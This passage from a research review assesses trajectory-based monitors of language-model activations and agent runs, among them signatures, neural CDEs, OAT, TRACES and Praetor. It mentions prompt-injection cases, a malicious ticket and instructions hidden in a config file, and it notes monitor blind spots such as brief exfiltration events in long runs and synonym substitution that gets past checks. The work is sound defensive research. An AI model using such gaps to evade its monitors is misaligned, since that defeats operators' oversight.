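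The difference in memory may matter more for long runs. Training through level-6 signatures of 32 paths, each with eight channels and 400 points, used 94.5 GB with keras_sig and 75 MB with pathsig. With 800 points, keras_sig ran out of memory. The savings would be useful when a path has one point per token, or when a neural network that prepares the channels has to be trained together with the detector.

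### Brief events in long runs

A low-order signature of a whole run can hide a brief event. Suppose a normal run has 500 reads and 500 sends in random order. S(read, send) then averages 125,000, with a standard deviation of about 4,570. If the agent makes five reads followed by five sends, perhaps to copy out five files, the order of those ten actions raises the term by only 12.5 compared with a random order. That is 0.003 standard deviations, which is too small to detect.

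In a window that contains only those ten steps, S(read, send) is 25. The average for five reads and five sends in random order is 12.5, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the event is now 2.6 standard deviations above the average. That still doesn't prove anything, because if the run consists of 100 such windows, that exact sequence will appear by chance in about 9 per cent of normal runs.

Morrill and colleagues compare several ways to choose windows. Sliding windows of fixed length move along the run. Expanding windows all start at the beginning and get longer. Dyadic windows cover the whole run, then each half, each quarter and so on, so four levels give 15 windows. Joining all 15 signatures multiplies the number of terms by 15, which makes the shortage of runs worse. Comparing short windows with each other eases the shortage, because a hundred runs with 100 windows each give 10,000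 examples. That is enough to estimate a covariance for 780 terms, although windows from the same run are not independent.

Computing the signature of each overlapping window separately repeats much of the same work. *Signatory* (2020) describes a library that stores intermediate results so that it can quickly produce the signature of any interval, using Chen's identity to cancel the part of the run before the window. Nygaard warns that this cancellation can be numerically unstable on long sequences. After 500 reads, for example, the fourth-order term for reads alone is about 2.6 billion. Single-precision numbers of that size are 256 apart, so the same term for a window with five reads, about 26, would be lost to rounding. Nygaard's library instead computes each window directly and handles all of them in one call.

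Windows lose the order of events that are far apart. If the agent opens a password file at step 3 and sends a message at step 900, no ten-step window contains both, so S(password, send) is zero in every window. A basepoint can recover some of this order, because its jump from zero carries the running totals into each window. A window in which the agent sends its first message then has S(password, send) = 1 if the agent had already opened the file, and 0 if it had not. But the jump contains only totals, so the order of events before the window is still lost.

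## Experiments on the activations of language models

A neural CDE can use a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and it beats a classifier on the last token when the statements are almost identical. Simpler measurements of the activation path can predict whether a model's answer will be correct. However, a single activation or the length of the text contains much of the same signal. Nobody appears to have computed the signature of a model's activations as it works.

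### Neural differential equations on true and false statements

The most direct test of neural CDEs on activations is *HD-NDEs* (2025), which tries to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements in a model's output. The program records a language model's last-layer activation at every token of a statement, then uses PCA to reduce each activation from several thousand numbers to 1,024. It joins these points into a path, runs a neural CDE along it, and converts the resulting states into a probability that the statement is false. Training is supervised, using labeled statements.

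The study also tested a neural ODE and a neural stochastic differential equation (neural SDE), which adds learned random noise to a neural ODE. The main baseline was a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) that used only the last token's activation.

The harder of two tests used 500 to 560 statements on each of four subjects: companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions. GPT-4o reversed the meaning of statements while changing as few words as possible, such as by adding "doesn't" to a sentence about the earth orbiting the sun. The easier test used four question-answering datasets. For each question, the researchers chose the true and false answers whose wording differed most. The table gives AUROC, and its last two columns are averages of the published scores.

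| Method | Companies, Llama-2-7B | Companies, Vicuna-13B | Four subjects, six models | Question answering, Vicuna-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token probe | 0.540 | 0.682 | 0.618 | 0.900 |
| Neural ODE | 0.597 | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.894 |
| Neural CDE | 0.659 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.915 |
| Neural SDE | 0.738 | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.895 |

The neural CDE beat the last-token probe by 14 points on the near-identical statements and by less than 2 on question answering. *HD-NDEs* attributes this gap to where the texts differ. If only a word in the middle changes, the activations at the last token are nearly the same, so a probe there has little information to separate the texts, whereas the last activation is enough if the whole answer changes. By the same reasoning, a path method should help most with an agent that does something wrong halfway through a run and then finishes normally.

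The results for the other two equations make it doubtful that following the path caused the improvement. Only the CDE follows the path of activations, while the path affects the ODE and the SDE only through their starting state. Yet the SDE did as well as the CDE on average, and the ODE achieved more than half of the CDE's gain over the probe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a larger network, or from how the starting state summarises the activations.

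The way GPT-4o reversed the statements may also have helped. If it usually made a true statement false by adding a negation, a classifier could learn to label negated statements as false without detecting whether they are. After training only on the other three subjects, the neural CDE scored 0.801 on inventions, compared with 0.654 for the last-token probe. This doesn't rule out the shortcut, because GPT-4o reversed the statements about inventions in the same way. A classifier given only the words would have been a useful check.

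The comparison also lacks an LSTM and a probe on the average of all the activations. Either would have shown whether the differential equation added anything beyond access to every token. Each text is a sentence or a short answer written by a person or another model. The activations come from six models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a neural CDE could monitor a current model through a task of a hundred thousand tokens.

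Accuracy kept improving with more PCA components, up to the maximum of 1,024, which is discouraging for signatures. A signature of 1,024 channels has more than a million terms at level 2 alone. If the five or ten components that a signature can handle leave out most of the relevant information, its record of order will not make up for the loss.

### Net change and path length

Other researchers have measured simple properties of the path directly, without training a network. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, studied three open reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. They divided each reasoning text into N segments of 500 tokens, averaged the activations within each segment, and computed three numbers at every layer:

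- Net change is the distance between the first and last segment averages, divided by N.
- Cumulative change is the sum of the distances between consecutive segment averages.
- Aligned change is the average cosine of the angle between each movement and the overall movement from first to last.

Suppose three segments have the two-component activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The distance from first to last is 5, so the net change is 5/3. The cumulative change is 3 + 4 = 7, and the aligned change is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

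The first level of the path's signature is the overall movement, (3, 4), and net change is the length of that vector. Cumulative change is the length of the path. No single signature term equals it, but the lead-lag transform gives a similar quantity, the sum of the squared movements.

None of the three measures depends on the order of the movements. If the second component had changed first, the path would have gone through (0, 4) and all three values would be the same, but the signed area, which enters the signature at level 2, would change from +6 to −6. The study therefore tests whether a path's size and directness are informative, but not whether the order of its movements is.

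The models answered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics problems and route-planning puzzles, five times each. The average AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. Measures of the model's confidence in its answer did worse, with the best at 0.59. Correct answers tended to follow paths with a larger net change, a smaller cumulative change and better alignment. Results varied a lot between tasks. For Qwen3-14B, cumulative change had an AUROC of 0.95 on mathematics, which had only 30 problems, and 0.66 on science.

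Vilas and colleagues also tested a rule that accepts an answer as soon as one of the measures passes a threshold, and otherwise takes a majority vote among five answers. Compared with always taking the vote, the rule used 48 per cent fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 per cent.

### Longer texts have different paths

Length alone could produce the same pattern. The table compares a short text with a longer one for a hypothetical model in which every movement of the activations is one unit long and at right angles to all the others.

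| Measure | 4 movements | 16 movements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net change | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cumulative change | 4 | 16 |
| Aligned change | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The longer text has a smaller net change, a larger cumulative change and worse alignment, like the incorrect answers, even though the model's activations changed in the same way throughout. Models often write more on hard problems and get more of them wrong, so all three measures could partly reflect the number of tokens.

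Vilas and colleagues tested length by choosing the shortest of five answers, which gave accuracy 1.4 per cent lower on average than taking a majority vote. They conclude that length is an unreliable guide. But this test compares answers to the same question, whereas their AUROC also compares answers to different questions, where length can reflect difficulty. They don't report an AUROC for length.

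In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) measured this effect. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, recording activations at every tenth token while the models solved 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logic. Their main measure was directness, the distance between the ends of the activation path divided by the path's length. For a random walk, directness is roughly one over the square root of the number of steps, so it falls from about 0.1 at 100 steps to 0.01 at 10,000.

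On the programming problems, directness at first seemed to fall sharply as difficulty rose, with a median correlation of −0.73 across the reasoning models. The researchers then predicted directness from the logarithm of the text's length and kept only the part that length did not explain. After this correction, the reasoning models' median correlation was +0.41, meaning that harder problems tended to have more direct paths, while the ordinary models' was −0.04. The reasoning models' corrected median was +0.05 on mathematics and +0.26 on the logic puzzles, where the ordinary models' was +0.24.

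The evidence for the length confound is stronger than the evidence for the corrected result. Correcting with one over the square root of length instead of the logarithm ranked the models' corrected correlations almost identically (agreement of 0.96). Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave a ranking unrelated to the original (−0.003), and comparing problems of similar length partly reversed the original ranking (−0.62). Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming remained under all four corrections, but its size varied.

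Length also affected the number of principal components needed to capture 90 per cent of a path's variation. On programming tasks, the median correlation between this number and difficulty dropped from +0.65 to +0.18 after correcting for length. An analyst who fits PCA separately to each run could therefore mistake a long run for a complicated one.

### Why signatures inherit the length problem

If the time channel counts tokens, the first-order term S(time) equals the number of tokens. A classifier given the signature could put all its weight on that term and achieve a respectable AUROC without using the activations.

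Rescaling time to go from 0 to 1 on every path, as *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) does for its input paths, makes S(time) equal to 1 for every run. But the activation terms still grow with the length of the run, and leaving out the time channel would not change this. If activations moved like a random walk, four times as many steps would typically double the first-order terms, and the higher-order terms would grow faster. A neural CDE has the same problem, because it can learn to add up time or movement in its hidden state.

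A one-class detector is especially sensitive to run length. If most normal runs of the ticket agent have about ten steps, a harmless run of forty steps would have unusually large signature terms and probably trigger a false alarm. A long run is sometimes a bad sign, for example when an agent is stuck in a loop, but a step counter detects that with less computation.

To check whether a detector relies on length, a team can report the AUROC of length alone, compare runs of similar length, or score every run after the same number of tokens. It can also predict each feature from length and keep only the part that length doesn't predict, although the disagreement between corrections is a reason to try more than one. With a one-class detector, the team can compare each new run only with normal runs of similar length, but this leaves fewer examples for each comparison.

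### The order of movements between layers

Activations can also form a path through the layers of the model. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) subtracted each layer's activation from the next layer's for every token. They then trained an LSTM on the sequence of differences, going through all the layers for the first token, then the second and so on, to judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct.

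This is one of the few experiments on activations that tests the effect of order directly. The researchers compared the LSTM with a network that received the same differences but averaged over them, which discards their order. They trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on nine, including its training dataset. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
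| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the middle layer | 71.0 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| Differences, order ignored | 72.7 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Differences in order | 79.6 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Raw activations in order | 83.8 | 78.1 | 71.8 |

Keeping the order improved accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Some of that gain may come from the LSTM being a different kind of network, but the result is the best evidence here that the order of changes in activations is informative.

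Most of this information probably concerns the order of the layers. When Damirchi and colleagues kept only the middle layer, so that the sequence ran only along the tokens, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with ARC-Challenge and 72.5 per cent with ARC-Easy, about the same as a linear probe. When they kept all the layers but only the last token, it was 73.7 and 77.5 per cent. A path method for agents would normally follow one layer through a run, which is closer to the middle-layer version that did not help. However, these texts are very short, and the order of the tokens could matter more in a run with many steps.

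The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scored 96.9 per cent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, while an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1 per cent. There is no obvious reason why training on different questions would work better, so something in how the tests present the answers may have raised the score.

Simple summaries of the same paths, including speed, acceleration, curvature and total length, predicted correctness inconsistently across datasets and models. Damirchi and colleagues point out that each summary is a single magnitude, which discards the direction of movement. A signature keeps direction, so these results are not evidence against using signatures.

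The last row of the table is relevant to whether to add a basepoint. A signature without one contains only changes, but raw activations did better than differences with two of the three training sets. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also argues that what a model is computing depends on where its activations are as well as how they move. But raw activations did much worse when training used OpenBookQA. The researchers suggest that the LSTM had learned from the wording of that dataset's prompts. Including the starting position can therefore add useful information, but it also gives the classifier more ways to recognise the topic instead of the behaviour.

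### How much the path adds to a single activation

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared a path feature with the final activation alone. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps and recorded the activation just before each step began. Their best features combined the activation just before the final answer with the change over the last step. They applied PCA to these features, then used a linear classifier to predict whether the answer would be correct.

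The AUROC peaked at 0.87 at layer 29 and averaged 0.83 over all layers. The final activation alone averaged 0.81, so the change over the last step added only about 0.02. Features from the first two or three steps averaged between 0.61 and 0.63. The path features therefore worked mainly at the end of the reasoning, when a monitor has little time left to intervene.

This study controlled for length better than most. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, while the path features averaged 0.85 over three random seeds. Balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions barely changed the path features' AUROC. But the classifier did not transfer well. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on the original problems to 0.73 on harder mathematics, 0.64 on general knowledge questions, and 0.60 on the original problems when the model could lay out its answer freely. An agent's steps vary far more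 in form than the steps in these answers.

Sun and colleagues also built something close to a one-class detector. They averaged the activations of correct solutions at each step to get an ideal path, then measured how far a new solution had strayed from it, both at the current step and in total. They set a threshold for each distance using other labelled solutions, including incorrect ones. When either distance crossed its threshold, they pushed the model's activations back towards the ideal path. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 per cent on problems with six steps but hardly changed on those with five or fewer. The method matches solutions by step number, which makes sense for similar school problems but not for agents, whose runs may be padded.

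A single activation can sometimes predict whether a model will succeed before it has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a linear probe on the activation at the last token of a programming prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. The model had not yet generated any tokens to form a path, so the probe probably detected how hard the problem was for the model.

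Question difficulty could explain other early predictions of correctness. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), which uses "signatures" in the everyday sense, predicted correctness from the shape of the activation path over the first 64 tokens. The AUROC was 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Fixing the number of tokens removes the length confound, but the test had only 86 questions with three answers each. On most questions, the three answers were all correct or all incorrect, so a classifier that recognised hard questions would have done well.

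*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, activations contributed little to comparisons between different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Comparing answers to the same question is the fairer test for a monitor, because an agent can misuse its access on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

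### Pooled probes on long inputs

A path method must also outperform pooling, which combines the activations or scores of all tokens and ignores their order. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) uses the simplest form of pooling as its baseline. It averages the activations over all layers and tokens and passes the result to a small network. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) keeps more detail by recording the peak and several quantiles of the activations across tokens, as well as differences between layers.

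The choice of pooling matters most on long inputs. Suppose a probe scores every token, and scores on ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a run of 100,000 tokens, the agent copies out a password, and 20 tokens score 6. This raises the average score by 0.0012, which is too small to detect because the averages of ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 0.0032. If the monitor instead uses the highest score and raises an alarm above 5, it catches the event and gives a false alarm in about 3 per cent of ordinary runs.

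Peak scores also depend on length. With the same threshold, a million-token run would give a false alarm about 25 per cent of the time, so the threshold has to rise with length.

A pooled peak is a hard baseline to beat when one step is clearly suspicious on its own. A low-order signature of the whole run could easily miss such a step, as in the earlier example of five reads and five sends in a run of a thousand actions. The signature is more likely to beat the baseline when each step looks ordinary and only the order is suspicious, such as when an agent reads customer records and then writes to an outside address. Even then, the activation at the second step may already reflect the first, so a probe on that activation alone might be enough.

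### The missing experiment with signatures

Five searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no study that applied the signature transform to the activations of a language model as it generates text. The searches covered only arXiv, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

The most closely related results use signatures for other purposes. *Transformers with Signatures* computes signatures of input paths and feeds them to a transformer, and *From Path Signatures to Sequential Modeling* (2026) uses them in reinforcement learning from recorded data. The mood-change network of Tseriotou and colleagues is the closest of these, but the vectors in its path describe posts that people wrote.

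A first experiment could use existing data, without running any language models. Gjølbye and colleagues have published about 3 terabytes of activations from their reasoning and ordinary models, together with the text each model wrote. A researcher could compute signatures at levels 1, 2 and 3 from a few PCA components and use them to predict whether each solution was correct. If, on solutions of equal length, level 2 predicted correctness better than level 1, the final activation, a pooled probe and an LSTM, that would be the first direct evidence that signatures extract useful information from the order of a model's activations.

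## Experiments on the trajectories of AI agents

A neural CDE trained only on an agent's successful runs can help find the mistakes in its failed runs, but it does so only slightly better than detectors that look at each step separately. It beat prompted language models by a much wider margin, although the test favoured the neural CDE in several ways. Papers on other monitors report larger gains from using the order of an agent's steps, but most of their comparisons also change something else.

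### How the neural CDE learns from successful runs

Yeh and colleagues call their detector OAT, short for One-class Agent Tracing. It learns to reconstruct the steps of successful runs, then scores each step of a failed run by how badly it reconstructs that step.

OAT turns each step into a vector of 64 numbers by averaging Qwen3.5-27B's last-layer activations over the step's tokens and compressing the result with PCA. The user's request also gets a vector, which sets the neural CDE's starting state. A natural cubic spline joins the request and the steps into a path, with a time channel that runs from 0 at the request to 1 at the last step. As the neural CDE follows the path, a linear map turns its state at each step into a reconstruction of that step's vector. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the actual vector. For example, if each vector had only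 two numbers, a reconstruction of (1, 2) for a step at (3, 1) would give a score of 2² + 1² = 5.

OAT adds a gate to a standard neural CDE. A small network takes the path's speed as input and multiplies the movement in each channel by a number between 0 and 1 before that movement reaches the state. The gate is meant to limit how much unfamiliar movements affect the state when OAT processes a kind of run it was not trained on.

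OAT can flag either the three highest-scoring steps of a run or every step that scores above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold at the score that 20 per cent of steps in held-out successful runs exceed.

The training runs come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that require an agent to combine tools such as databases and web search. Yeh and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on 203 of the tasks and counted a run as successful if its answer satisfied every claim on the task's checklist. This gave 103 successes and 100 failures. They dropped 12 failures that were not the agent's fault and marked the mistaken steps in the other 88 by hand. They trained their model on about 80 of the successful runs and used the rest to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold.

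A second test used Who&When, the 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues annotated. In these runs, teams of agents built on GPT-4o answer questions that involve web browsing, files and code. The label marks only the earliest decisive mistake. Runs average 20 steps and 6,800 tokens in Who&When, and 7 steps and about 4,000 tokens in MCP-Atlas. Runs in both datasets are far shorter than the tasks that operators most want to monitor.

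### How much better it finds mistakes

The table gives averages over failed runs. The one-class SVM and the isolation forest used the same kind of step vectors but scored each step separately. Yeh and colleagues ran these two methods only on MCP-Atlas.

| Method | F1, MCP-Atlas | AUROC, MCP-Atlas | F1, Who&When | AUROC, Who&When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.137 | 0.547 |
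| One-class SVM | 0.411 | 0.569 | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.151 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| OAT, top three steps | 0.420 | 0.629 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
| OAT, threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.211 | 0.758 |

Yeh and colleagues emphasise OAT's lead of 20 percentage points in F1 over the prompted models. Its F1 lead over the isolation forest is 0.024 with the threshold and 0.009 with the top three steps. Its AUROC is 0.04 higher than the isolation forest's, but even that could be partly luck, because choosing a step at random scored 0.529 on these 88 runs when it should average about 0.5.

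F1 also depends heavily on how many steps a method flags. A single random step was the labelled mistake in 13.7 per cent of the Who&When runs. Three random steps would include it about three times as often, in 41 per cent of runs, for an F1 of about 0.21. OAT's top three steps include it in 45 per cent of runs, for an F1 of 0.225. A similar estimate for MCP-Atlas gives three random steps an F1 of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.420 for OAT's top three. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that much of OAT's F1 lead over GPT-4o and GPT-5 comes from flagging more steps.

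AUROC avoids this problem because it uses the ranking of all the steps. OAT's 0.758 on Who&When is well above chance and is the strongest result in the study. It is also surprising, because the detector did better on unfamiliar runs than on the kind it was trained on. One possible reason is that Who&When mixes very different kinds of step. For example, if the agent that only executes code is rarely to blame, a detector could rank steps fairly well by recognising which agent acted. Testing an isolation forest on the same runs would have shown how much of the result this explains.

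### What the path contributes

OAT's training objective has a trivial solution because the path that drives the model includes the step being scored. Suppose the state has 64 components that start at the request's vector, the gate stays open, and the learned function adds each movement of the path to the matching component. The state then equals the actual vector at every step, so the reconstruction is perfect and every anomaly score is zero, even for the worst mistakes. A small network trained on about 80 runs evidently does not reach this solution, since its errors carry some information. However, those errors measure how hard a step is to copy rather than how surprising it is given the earlier steps.

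Yeh and colleagues found that OAT consistently did better than a recurrent network, and concluded that a continuous model describes an agent's dynamics more accurately. But OAT's advantage over both the recurrent network and a neural ODE could come from having more information. OAT had access to each step itself, while the recurrent network had to predict it from the earlier steps and the neural ODE was given only the user's request. A simple check would be to shuffle the steps of each run before training and testing, which should make a detector that relies on order perform worse.

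The gate raised AUROC on Who&When by 0.172 and lowered performance on MCP-Atlas by 0.028. Without it, OAT would have scored about 0.586 on Who&When, almost the same as GPT-5. If the gate closed completely, the state would stay at its starting value, and the reconstruction would be the same for every step. The anomaly score would then be each step's distance from a fixed point, which ignores the order of the steps. The gate may therefore help on unfamiliar runs partly by making OAT behave more like a detector that scores steps separately.

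The gate may also be correcting for run length. The time channel always goes from 0 to 1, so a path with twenty steps moves nearly three times as fast as one with seven steps and the same movements between steps. An ordinary neural CDE is insensitive to this difference in speed, but the gate responds to it directly.

The Who&When result also relies on a correction called correlation alignment, which transforms the new vectors so that their variances and covariances match those of the MCP-Atlas vectors. Yeh and colleagues fitted this transformation on all 184 test runs, without using the labels. When they fitted it on four-fifths of the runs and tested on the remaining fifth, every score fell, although they describe the results as competitive with GPT-5. Either way, an operator would need a batch of failed runs from the new system before using the detector on it.

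Individual runs give some idea of what OAT responds to. In one, the agent failed to look up the oldest hospital in the United States and made up an answer at step 7. OAT gave that step a very high score and the final answer, which repeated the error, a lower one. In another, the agent wrongly decided at step 1 that it had no tool for opening a file. OAT gave that step a low score and step 11, where the agent reported that it could not access the file, a high one. Successful runs seldom end with the agent reporting failure, so that message would look unusual even to a detector given no other steps.

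Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an anomalous step may not be the cause of the failure, and that mistakes can look normal. They also note that successful runs may be rare or hard to define for some tasks.

### Ordinary runs and live monitoring

Yeh and colleagues designed OAT for runs that have already failed. It would raise far too many alarms if it were used on all of an agent's runs, because its threshold flags about 20 per cent of the steps in ordinary runs. If the steps were independent, 79 per cent of ordinary seven-step runs would contain at least one flag.

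The published averages imply roughly 1.7 flags per failed MCP-Atlas run and 1.4 per successful one, so counting flags would barely distinguish failed runs from successful ones. If one run in ten failed, only about one flag in twenty would mark a real mistake.

Yeh and colleagues also report that the first step OAT flags comes before the labelled mistake in 68 per cent of Who&When runs and after it in 32 per cent. They take this to mean that OAT finds the onset of an error twice as often as its later symptoms. However, the label marks the earliest decisive mistake, so a flag before it is more likely to be a false alarm. The 68 per cent presumably also includes flags on the mistake itself. The highest-scoring step falls before the mistake in half the runs and after it in the other half.

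The detector takes 7 milliseconds for an average MCP-Atlas run and 16 for a Who&When run, while the prompted models take between 4 and 40 seconds. The detector's times exclude extracting the activations, which adds no time if the agent's own model supplies them and otherwise adds about a second per run on two data-centre graphics cards. OAT also worked with activations from three other open models that read the transcripts, with only a small loss of accuracy.

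Despite its speed, the detector can't monitor a run live, because it can score a step only after the run has ended. Its natural cubic spline depends on later steps, and its time channel divides each step's number by the total number of steps, so step 5 falls at 0.5 in a run of ten steps and at 0.25 in a run of twenty. Replacing the spline with Morrill, Yang and colleagues' rectilinear path and the time channel with a plain step counter would remove both obstacles, but the detector would have to be retrained and might become less accurate.

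### What order adds to other monitors

Several other monitors give evidence about order without using signatures or neural CDEs. Li and colleagues' TRACES monitor reads activations from an observer model and passes each step's features, along with their change since the previous step, to a GRU. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a GRU on text embeddings of the steps in an agent's plan. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, which blocks any tool call that doesn't follow from the calls before it.

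The table compares each monitor with a version or rival that ignores order. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Study | Measure | Order ignored | Order used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues | F1 for mistaken steps | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| Li and colleagues | F1 for unsafe runs | 0.726 | 0.863 |
| Li and colleagues | Ranking of unfinished runs | 0.761 | 0.779 |
| Advani | F1 for anomalous runs | About 0.82 | 0.92 |
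| Dang | Attacks that succeed | 12.8% | 2.2% |

Li and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these tests. Their order-blind version used the same features and whole-run labels as the full model, but scored each step separately and combined the highest scores. It caught 62 per cent of unsafe runs, while the full model caught 92 per cent. Removing only the changes between steps lowered F1 from 0.863 to 0.765. Those changes also drive a neural CDE, so this result is encouraging for path methods.

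The results are less encouraging for ranking unfinished runs, where information about order raised the score by less than 0.02. This score measures how well a model separates unsafe runs from safe ones before they end, without depending on a threshold, and guessing would score 0.5. The full model raised an alarm before the end in 41 per cent of unsafe runs, compared with 23 per cent for the order-blind version, but its early alarms were correct less often (76 per cent, compared with 96). The order-blind version might have shown a similar trade-off with a lower threshold. Order may also matter more once a run is complete.

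TRACES learned eight recurring patterns in the activations, and Li and colleagues inspected the steps that best matched each one. About half of all runs were unsafe. For a pattern in which tools return irrelevant web pages and the agent continues anyway, 97 per cent of the best-matching steps came from unsafe runs, compared with only 57 per cent for a pattern involving credentials and sensitive accounts. The detector therefore seems to rely more on signs of malfunctioning tools than on signs of sensitive access. This could reflect a real cause of unsafe behaviour or a quirk of the benchmark's synthetic runs.

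Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and applied three standard anomaly detectors, none of which had an F1 above 0.69. The final model, a GRU, reached 0.92, but besides using the order of the steps, it also learns to check whether a plan suits the user's task. A model that ignores order scored about 0.82 when trained to make that check, and the GRU also scored 0.82 when trained only to make it. The rest of the improvement came from also training the GRU to reconstruct the sequence of steps.

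Detecting the anomalies in this test may not require knowing the order of the steps either. GPT-5 created them by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good plans, such as a search for new apps in a request about phone contracts. Such a step is out of place wherever it appears, and the insertions also make the plan longer. The model's F1 was 0.96 on plans of two to five steps and 0.87 on plans of eleven steps or more. Advani attributes the drop to the GRU having to fit the whole plan into 128 numbers. A neural CDE with a fixed-size state, or a truncated signature, could have the same limitation.

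Advani also reports that the model flagged 92 per cent of the Who&When runs. Every Who&When run failed, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100 per cent. The model was also trained on plans from quite different sources, and may have flagged these runs only because they differed from its training data.

*The Geometry of Reasoning Failure* (Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin) reduces an agent's reasoning to a path with a single channel, which measures how abstract or detailed each piece of text is. A classifier using features of the path's shape predicted a coding agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89. On science questions, using these features to reject weak answers worked better than using length alone at every rejection rate. The method failed on reasoning from Qwen3-30B and on multiple-choice science questions, so the signal depends on the model and the task.

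### Rules about which tool may follow which

Praetor uses order more explicitly than any of the neural monitors. From a collection of normal runs, it records which tool calls follow the last three tools used. For each permitted call, it also records the normal range of inputs, such as the email addresses an agent writes to. Dang gives the example of a customer-service agent that always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If a malicious ticket persuades the agent to send an email straight after reading, Praetor blocks the message because no normal run contains that sequence.

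In three structured workflows, 2.2 per cent of attacks succeeded against Praetor and 12.8 per cent against Aegis, a scanner that judges each call on its own. Praetor's checks caused about 2 per cent of legitimate tasks to fail. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of call order, because Praetor also learned the normal inputs of the agent it was protecting.

Dang tested the rules about order and the checks on inputs separately by adding data-theft sequences to the start of 1,000 normal runs. The order rules stopped all but 14. The input checks stopped those 14, although with so few cases their true miss rate could be as high as 23 per cent. This is good evidence that order can expose a clumsy attack. Only the input checks can catch an attacker who imitates the normal sequence, and replacing words with synonyms got past Praetor's approximate text checks 18 per cent of the time. Dang concludes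 that sensitive inputs need an exact list of permitted values as the final defence.

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also learns the normal order of tool calls, then has a language model write rules about their meaning. One rule in its simulated clinic is that a patient with knee pain should be sent to orthopaedics. The system arranges tools in levels by their dependencies, so it can accept harmless variations, such as visiting two departments in either order.

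Removing these levels reduced F1 from 0.948 to 0.499 when GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rules, and from 0.965 to 0.756 when DeepSeek-V3 did. Much of the drop probably came from worse rules, because the levels also determine how the system divides runs before writing them. Without the levels, one rule combined visits to three medical departments. Losing information about order can't explain a drop that large, since accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B fell to 42 per cent on a test where guessing gets 50.

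A trial inside a company gives more direct evidence that some attacks disturb the order of an agent's actions. The agent normally ran code to verify a suspected vulnerability and then wrote its report. One attack used instructions hidden in a configuration file to make the agent write the report first. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such disturbances. If verification and reports each had their own channel, a signature would also show the reversal at level 2, because S(verify, report) would be 0 instead of 1.

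Praetor stores only the last three tools, so it can miss links between distant steps, as short signature windows do. Its practical advantage is that it can block a forbidden call immediately and show the operator which rule the call broke.

### Language models as the baseline

A prompted language model is the simplest monitor to set up because it can read the transcript in order without training on normal runs. Its results vary greatly between studies. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, which they call TrajAD, on more than 60,000 runs, half of them with planted errors. The table compares prompted models with specialised monitors by F1.

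| Study | What the monitor must find | Prompted model | Specialised monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues | Mistaken steps in failed runs | GPT-4o, 0.212 | 0.435 |
| Advani | Plans with inserted steps | Gemini Flash 1.5, 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Liu and colleagues (TrajAD) | Runs with planted errors | Qwen3-4B, 0.704 | 0.818 |
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | Abnormal clinic runs | GPT-OSS-120B, 0.865 | 0.948 |
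| Li and colleagues | Unsafe runs | GPT-5.2, 0.620 | 0.863 |

The prompted models were best at deciding whether something was wrong with a whole run, and much worse at finding the exact step. In the TrajAD study, they correctly identified both the step and the faulty text in at most 9 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for TrajAD. But those models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so this is little evidence of what a large model can do.

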